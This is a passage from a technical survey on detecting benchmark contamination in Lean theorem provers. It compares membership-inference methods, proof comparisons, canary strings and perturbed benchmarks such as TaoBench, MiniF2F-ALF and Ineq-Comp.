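A high contamination score doesn't prove that the test items leaked. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, its score also became very high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. They consider this useful, because a model that has adapted to a benchmark's style may do better on it than its general ability warrants. For provers, however, it makes leakage hard to distinguish from training on similar problems. Many developers train on thousands of competition problems translated into Lean. Their provers might get high contamination scores on miniF2F because they have adapted to its format, even if the developers had removed every test theorem.

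### Testing single theorems

Estimating leakage for a prover requires checking individual theorems, because a developer may have removed some from the training data and missed others. Membership inference methods try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Some use the overall probability the model assigns to the text, and some use only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unfamiliar text contains more of these. Others compare the model's probability with a second model's, or with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

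Fu and colleagues tested methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. They found that methods based on three common assumptions could do about as badly as random guessing on pretraining data. Earlier studies they review had similar results on the Pile, a public text collection. Fu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn the general patterns of their data without memorizing individual items. Some apparent successes in other studies came from differences between the seen and unseen texts. If the seen texts are older, for example, a method may only be detecting the change in topics. The same error could easily occur when comparing old and new Mathlib theorems.

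This seems to conflict with the finding of Schaeffer and colleagues that a single leaked copy of MATH made small models noticeably better at predicting its solutions. But they had also trained comparable models without the leak, so they could estimate how a clean model would perform. Someone testing a finished prover usually has no such model, and wants an answer for one theorem rather than an average over 5,000 problems.

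### After reinforcement learning

Most of these detectors were designed for models that have only been pretrained, but provers usually also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, examined how this later training affects ten detection methods. They fine-tuned two open models on half of the problems in several mathematics and science benchmarks and checked whether the methods could tell these problems from the other half.

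Some detection methods worked fairly well before reinforcement learning. Afterward they were less accurate, but the models kept most of the improvement in their benchmark scores. In another experiment, models that could already reason well were trained on the leaked problems in a final round of fine-tuning. Nearly all the methods then did little better than guessing, because the models had also become more confident on similar problems they hadn't been trained on, which made the leaked and unseen problems look alike.

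Wang and colleagues used ordinary questions with short answers, and formal proofs could behave differently. But many provers are trained in the same two stages, so a negative result from these detectors on a finished prover is weak evidence that its training data contained no test problems. Developers could run the tests on versions of the model from before reinforcement learning, but outsiders can do this only if the developers release those versions.

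### Comparing generated proofs with published ones

Outsiders may be able to examine only the output of a closed commercial model. *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* compares COPRA's 75 accepted proofs on miniF2F with those in the benchmark's repository. The repository had proofs for 56 of the theorems.

| Published proof | Proved by COPRA | Identical proof | Same first tactic |
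|---|---|---|---|
| A single tactic without arguments | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Two tactics | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| Longer or more complex | 17 | 0 | 4 |

The paper describes all the proofs identical to published ones as having one tactic, but its table also lists five with two tactics. Excluding the 17 single-tactic matches, 53 of the remaining 58 proofs either differ from the published proof or had no published proof to compare with. The developers take this as a sign that leakage contributed little. They add that GPT-4 did much worse when they simply asked it for proofs, which they would not expect if it had memorized them. This is stronger evidence against complete recall than against partial recall, since a search can use a half-remembered proof that would fail in one attempt.

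If a model's proof matches the published one, the strength of that evidence for leakage depends on how likely the match was without leakage. Let q be the chance that a model that has never seen the published proof writes the same one, and m the chance for a model that has seen it. A match multiplies the odds that the model has seen the proof by m/q, and a different proof multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − q).

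If the published proof is the single tactic `norm_num`, a model that never saw it in training might write it 30% of the time and a model that did might write it 60% of the time, so a match only doubles the odds of exposure. For a 20-line proof, the chances might be one in a million and 5%, so a match would multiply the odds by 50,000. A different proof would barely change the odds, multiplying them by 0.95, because even an exposed model would usually write something else.

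COPRA's results contain no match that would settle whether leakage occurred, and the differences in the longer proofs are little evidence either way. Some differences have innocent explanations. For example, the repository's proof that 5³⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 takes many lines and first computes 5⁶, while COPRA used `norm_num` alone. But a model can also use memorized material without repeating it, such as by taking only the key substitution or adapting an informal solution, and comparing the text of the proofs would not reveal this.

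Poiroux and colleagues asked models to translate ProofNet's informal exercises into Lean and looked for signs that they had memorized the benchmark's formal versions. They found no exact matches, mainly because the benchmark uses theorem names such as `exercise_29_1`, which the models never wrote. After removing names, comments and differences in spacing, they found at most four matches per model among about 185 validation exercises. Most were very short. One was `¬ LocallyCompactSpace ℚ`, which states that the rational numbers aren't locally compact. There is almost no other natural way to write this in Lean, so a model could produce it without having memorized it.

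Poiroux and colleagues' check found a leak in the prompt rather than in the training data. A standard prompt for this task contains 12 worked examples, and four of them were also in ProofNet. As a result, the prompt included the answers to two validation problems. Poiroux and colleagues removed all four from the evaluation.

Researchers can also give a model a benchmark's name, or the first half of a problem, and see whether it recites the rest. Reciting a long, distinctive text is strong evidence of exposure, but failing to recite it isn't evidence that the model never saw it, because studies that Fu and colleagues review found that verbatim recall usually takes repeated exposure. Another method they discuss samples many answers to the same question and treats unusually similar ones as a sign of memorization. They warn of false alarms when a task allows few possible answers, as multiple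 choice does. Easy Lean theorems carry the same risk, since most good provers will try the same short proofs.

### Keeping test data out

Since detection is unreliable, benchmark makers try to make test data easier to exclude, for instance by adding canary strings. A canary string can also reveal leakage, because a model that assigns it a high probability has probably trained on a file containing it. Researchers have proposed planting watermarks in data for the same purpose. But a canary string works only on copies that still contain it, and someone who ports a theorem to Lean 4, posts a proof on a forum or prints one in a paper will usually leave it out.

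Xu and colleagues recommend encrypting test sets before putting them online, especially when problems and answers appear together. Web crawlers would then collect only unreadable text, while evaluators with the key could still run the benchmark. This would work for formal proofs written for a benchmark, but not for theorems already in Mathlib or competition problems with solutions online.

Blaauwbroek's minimum rules would require model developers to publish their pretraining data and remove the test set along with its documentation, papers and forks. The cleaning rules cover only material from the test project, so they would not remove the same theorem from an unrelated project or an informal proof in a textbook.

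In Rute's thread announcing Graph2Tac, Blaauwbroek also proposed a contest to test how well people can detect hidden test data. The organizers would choose a fixed test set of mathematical libraries, and contestants would submit a pretraining dataset with a copy of it hidden inside, in a form that a model could still learn from. An entry would count only if a model trained on it did much better than one trained on the clean version of the dataset. Other researchers would then look for the copy, and anyone who found it would win a beer. Another participant, Min-Hsien Weng, suggested running the contest on Kaggle, whose users have long experience with leaks in data-science competitions.

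Such a contest would produce a set of known leaks in formal mathematics, which most research on provers lacks, and the set could be used to measure how often each detection method fails. Deliberately hidden leaks are harder to detect than most accidental ones, so the results might overstate how often the methods fail on ordinary corpora. The contest would also be expensive, because each entry would require training two models.

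An easier measure is to have developers report what they know. Xu and colleagues propose that developers publish a Benchmark Transparency Card with each model, stating whether they trained on any part of a benchmark, including its test set, and whether they reworded or expanded the data. For a prover, a useful card would also name the base model and the benchmark version, describe how the developers searched each stage of training, and give the pass rate with and without the theorems they found. Readers can't interpret a report of no overlap unless they know whether the developers searched for exact text, theorem names or equivalent statements.

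Developers' reports about leakage can be wrong even when they are honest. Oren and colleagues note that bugs have caused developers' filters to fail, and that outsiders have to trust the results. Developers who build on a closed commercial model can report only on the training they did themselves.

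## Whether provers still succeed when familiar statements are changed

Changing the text of theorems while keeping the mathematics the same or about as hard should lower the score of a prover that relies on remembered text, while a prover that works out its proofs should do roughly as well as before. Outsiders can run this test on closed models because it requires neither the training data nor the model's probabilities. The test worked well in the planted-leakage experiments, where heavily contaminated models lost their gains once Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

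Those researchers also had clean models for comparison. With an ordinary prover, a drop can have other causes. Suppose that recall adds m points to the score on the original theorems and still adds m′ points after the change. Suppose also that the change would cost d points for a model with no memory of either version. Then

drop = (m − m′) + d.

Researchers can observe how far a prover's success rate drops when statements are changed, but not how much recall helped on the originals. The rate can drop without any recall if the changed statements are much harder. If a remembered proof still works after the change, recall helps almost as much as before, and the test misses the leak.

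| What changes | What stays the same | What a drop can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Definitions and the structure of the proof | Reliance on remembered text or on meaningful names |
| Definitions | The mathematical claim | Reliance on a familiar library, with its lemmas and automation |
| Mathematical content | The topic and, at best, the difficulty | Reliance on the solution to one particular problem, or simply a harder problem |

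### New names: the Obfuscated Natural Number Game

The Natural Number Game teaches Lean by having players build arithmetic from the Peano axioms, using a handful of simple tactics and no results from Mathlib. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, took 68 theorems from the game and scrambled the names of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem. The effect is roughly this (the scrambled names here are invented):

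```lean
theorem add_comm (a b : MyNat) : add a b = add b a
theorem qx7_Lp (a b : Vr0kt) : zW3 a b = zW3 b a
```

Li used six noise levels λ, from 0 (the original game) to 1 in steps of 0.2. At each level, a program replaced each character of a name with probability λ^2.5, and inserted and deleted some characters. It replaced about 10% of characters at level 0.4, 57% at 0.8 and all at 1. The prompt contained the definitions, the earlier theorems and the permitted tactics, all with matching names. Each of five models tried every theorem five times at every level, and Lean checked the proofs.

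For each model, Li tested whether accuracy differed among the six levels.

| Model | p-value for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.024 |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy, but the other three models showed no statistically significant change. All five took significantly longer to answer. Li concludes that the three models trained to reason at length can follow the logical structure without familiar names, while the other two rely on matching patterns in the names.

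The accuracy results don't rule out a loss for the three reasoning models. If scrambling had no effect on GPT-5, differences at least as large as those observed would occur about 9% of the time, so the result is compatible with a modest loss. The test was also for any difference among the six levels, so it is less sensitive to a steady decline than a test designed to detect one. Li did not directly test whether the reasoning models lost less than the others.

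Two other findings fit poorly with a simple recall explanation. Partial scrambling sometimes hurt more than complete scrambling, although complete scrambling should block recall more effectively. Li suggests that leftover fragments of familiar names mislead the models. The longer response times may also reflect output length, since random strings usually take more tokens to write than ordinary words.

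Renaming leaves the structure of arithmetic intact, so a model could still recognize that structure and recall a proof. Li found no answer that mentioned the Peano axioms or translated the names back, but a model could use the resemblance without mentioning it.

### The cost of unfamiliar names

To tell whether a model does worse on renamed statements because it memorized the originals or because new names are harder to handle, researchers need models that are known to have seen, or not seen, each task. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested such models on TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a computer system should behave. The models had to write a specification from an English description. This is different from proving a theorem, but a program can check the result exactly.

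The team split 111 tasks into halves and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half, along with 292 other tasks. Each of the 111 tasks was therefore in only one copy's fine-tuning data. The team tested both copies with the original names and with random ones, and graded the specifications by behavior on the 90 tasks where their grader worked.

Training on a task raised the pass rate by 7.6 points with the original names (m) and by 4.2 points with new names (m′). On tasks the model had not seen, renaming lowered the pass rate by 4.9 points (d). The total drop on seen tasks was therefore about 8 points (d + m − m′), and more than half of it had nothing to do with memory of those tasks. More than half of the benefit of having seen a task also remained after renaming. Attributing the whole drop to recall would therefore include losses unrelated to memory and miss the recall that remained.

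These estimates are rough. Memory accounted for about 3 points of the drop (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 7.3). For a second model, Gemma 4 31B, renaming caused a drop of only 1.3 points on unseen tasks, and that interval also included zero. The effect of strange names evidently varies between models, so there is no standard amount to subtract from Li's results.

Grading can also lower pass rates when names are changed. Under the usual grading for these tasks, renaming cut Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 28.3% to 18.2%. But in 78 of the 111 tasks, the checker required names that the description never mentioned. A model can often guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not a random string. When Bisharat and colleagues regraded the same answers by behavior, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell by only about 3 points and GPT-5's didn't fall. Li's prompts included the scrambled names, so this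 fault shouldn't affect the Natural Number Game results.

### New definitions: TaoBench

The mathematician Terence Tao has written a Lean companion to the textbook *Analysis I*. It constructs many basic objects from scratch instead of using Mathlib's versions. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 of the companion's exercises into a benchmark and adds a second version of each that uses Mathlib's definitions. For example, Tao defines the limit of a function with the ε and δ taught in a first analysis course, while Mathlib uses filters, which are more abstract.

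GPT-5.1 produced the Mathlib versions, and people with experience in both analysis and Lean checked them. They judged 108 pairs fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, and rewrote the remaining 11. Bad translations are therefore unlikely to explain the large differences in the scores.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 |
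| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 |

GPT-5.1, with far fewer attempts, did better than every specialized prover on Tao's versions but worse than most of them on Mathlib's. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to general models being better at using information in the prompt. They conclude that unfamiliar definitions are the main obstacle for provers, not the difficulty of the mathematics.

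The size of the gap depends strongly on how many of Tao's definitions an exercise needs. On the 35 exercises that need none, the models averaged 67.1% on Tao's versions and 68.1% on Mathlib's, so Tao's way of stating theorems does not by itself cause the gap. On the 34 that need ten or more, they averaged 6.4% on Tao's versions and 53.4% on Mathlib's. But the exercises with many definitions also have longer prompts and are concentrated in certain subjects. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 35 fewer exercises with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's, and 27 of those came from the set theory chapter.

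#### Longer prompts

A long prompt might distract a model even if the model understands every definition. To see whether the extra text helped or hurt, the team removed it and gave the models only the theorem statements. Every model did worse, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 49.3% to 30.0%. Taylor and colleagues say that definitions in the prompt can be harmful, but in this experiment the definitions helped on balance. A better test of distraction would add an equal amount of irrelevant code to the Mathlib versions.

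#### Missing lemmas

A more serious possibility is that the two versions require different amounts of work. The Mathlib version comes with the whole library, while each prompt with Tao's definitions includes only what Lean needs to compile the statement. These prompts leave out many lemmas that a reader of the textbook would already have proved, and the team notes that successful proofs often need material from outside the prompt.

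Changing the definitions used in an exercise can greatly reduce a prover's success rate. One exercise says that if P(m + 1) implies P(m) for every natural number m, and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. The prompt for Tao's version defines the numbers, addition and the ordering but gives no facts about them, so a prover has to prove the basic facts before it can start on the exercise. Even n + 0 = n requires a proof by induction from Tao's definition of addition.

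The Natural Number Game also defines numbers from scratch, but Li's prompts included the earlier theorems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant loss on the game even when all the names were random. This makes missing lemmas a plausible cause of much of the TaoBench gap, though the game is older and better known than Tao's Lean code. Rerunning TaoBench with the textbook's earlier lemmas in the prompt would show how much of the gap remains.

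#### Leaked solutions to the exercises

Leakage could widen or narrow the gap, depending on what leaked. A solution in ordinary prose could help with either version. A Lean solution written with Tao's definitions would mainly raise the score on Tao's versions and make the gap look smaller. A proof in Mathlib would mainly raise the score on the Mathlib versions and make the gap look larger. Mathlib already contains some of these results, such as the squeeze theorem, which says that a function trapped between two others with the same limit also has that limit.

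However, having a theorem in the library didn't guarantee success. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version of the squeeze theorem in 2 of 128 attempts and Mathlib's in none. Tao's ε–δ version lets a prover work with explicit inequalities, while Mathlib's requires it to handle filters. Nobody has searched the models' training data for solutions to these exercises, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from recalled proofs and how much from knowledge of Mathlib.

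### New mathematical content: MiniF2F-ALF

In June 2026, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, released a set of altered miniF2F problems along with a new family of Lean provers. To make this benchmark, MiniF2F-ALF, they took these steps:

1. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote five variants of each of the 244 test problems. It could simplify, generalize or restate a theorem, or turn part of the argument into a separate lemma. It also changed numbers and variable names.
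2. An embedding model compared each variant with the original, and the team kept the two that differed most. This left 488 statements.
3. A Claude model judged whether each statement was well formed, and the Lean compiler checked it.

The table gives scores with 32 attempts per problem. The exact figures for the altered problems come from the project's web page, Pythagoras-LM's *Pythagoras-Prover*.

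| Prover | Original miniF2F | MiniF2F-ALF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 79.7% | −2.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | 82.6% | −2.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 83.6% | −4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | −2.9 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | −4.7 |

Every prover scored slightly lower on the altered problems, but some of the drop may come from how Leang and colleagues compared the scores. They ran the altered problems themselves but took the DeepSeek and Goedel provers' original scores from their developers' papers. They also reran the Goedel provers on the original problems. Based on their problem-by-problem counts, the smaller Goedel model scored 83.2% on the originals and the larger one 86.9%, which reduces the drops to 0.6 and 3.3 points.

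Some of the altered statements may also be false. The team says its checks guarantee valid statements, but a false statement also compiles if its proof is left as `sorry`. At least one of four provers (both Goedel and both Pythagoras models) solved 420 of the 488 altered problems, so at most 68 are unprovable. If about 5% of the statements were false, that alone would explain the largest drop in the table. The new failures include more of the easier problems, which could mean that the provers are brittle or that the changes made some easy problems unprovable.

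The Pythagoras provers trained on about two million examples, most of them made with the same kinds of changes. Leang and colleagues argue that this training made the provers less sensitive to altered statements, and point out that the score of their 4-billion-parameter model fell less than that of the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model. But Pythagoras-Prover-32B had the largest drop, and the smaller Goedel model had a smaller drop than the smaller Pythagoras model. The results therefore don't show that this training reduced the drop.

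A small drop on altered versions of the same problems, such as from 90% to 85%, suggests that a prover wasn't mainly repeating exact proofs, since its score would then be expected to fall much further. It is weaker evidence that the prover wasn't relying on remembered ideas. Someone who knows the trick behind a competition problem can often use it after the numbers change, and so can a model that has seen the solution in prose.

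### Larger drops on composed inequalities

Other simple changes cause much larger drops. Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, wrote Lean proofs of 75 introductory Olympiad-style inequalities and made two variants of each. For one, they copied the inequality with new variables and multiplied or added the two copies. For the other, they made a small algebraic substitution, such as replacing each variable with its square. For example, if the original says that 2ab ≤ a² + b² for positive a and b, the doubled version is

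4abcd ≤ (a² + b²)(c² + d²).

A person who can prove the original problem can prove the doubled version by proving the original twice and multiplying the results. Yet with 3,200 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter Kimina prover solved 80% of the originals based on the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM), 44% of the doubled versions and 64% of the substituted ones. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B held up better overall, with gaps of 13 and 18 points, but its drop exceeded 20 points with only 32 attempts.

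The provers still did poorly when Zhao and colleagues put the formal proof of the original inequality in the prompt. A model given the proof doesn't have to remember it, so most of the difficulty must lie in adapting the proof, although the drops alone could suggest that the provers had memorized the originals. Most of the provers relied heavily on `nlinarith`, the tactic that proves 2ab ≤ a² + b² in one line, and seldom applied a named inequality such as AM-GM in their Lean code, even when they mentioned it in their comments. That tactic can easily fail on a product of four variables, even when it works on two.

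The measured drop also depends on the number of attempts. A general model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, solved 48% of the AM-GM originals and under 4% of the doubled versions with 32 attempts when it wrote Lean code without reasoning first. With 3,200 attempts, it solved 52% and 40%. A researcher who tested only 32 attempts would see almost no success on the doubled versions, even though the model could occasionally solve many of them.

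Training on varied statements hasn't solved the problem. *EvolProver* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on data that included equivalent versions of statements, such as ones with the assumptions reordered or the two sides of an equation swapped. With 32 attempts, it solved 52.2% of the original inequalities but only 34.0% of the variants. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on composed inequalities helped with new combinations of the inequalities used in training, but not with combinations of unfamiliar ones.

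### Remembered proofs or a familiar library

All four Lean tests included a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Its score showed no significant drop when names changed and fell about 3 points on the altered miniF2F problems. It fell more than 20 points on composed inequalities with 32 attempts, and 28 points when exercises used Tao's definitions. The model sizes and theorems differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if the prover's scores came mainly from exact recall, changing the names or the numbers should have lowered them much more.

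The large losses came when the prover had to combine proofs in a new way or work without Mathlib's usual definitions and lemmas. This suggests that provers rely more on familiar tools than on memorized proofs of particular theorems, though remembered ideas may also contribute. Most of the Lean evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and some weaknesses, such as trouble with new definitions, may have shrunk since.

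Knowing Mathlib well is also a legitimate skill. Most Lean users work with the library, so a prover's score on theorems stated in its terms is more relevant to them. The TaoBench and miniCTX results both suggest that a prover will succeed less often at first when someone is formalizing a new theory. But a working project accumulates its own lemmas, which the prover can read, so the drop in practice may be smaller than on TaoBench.
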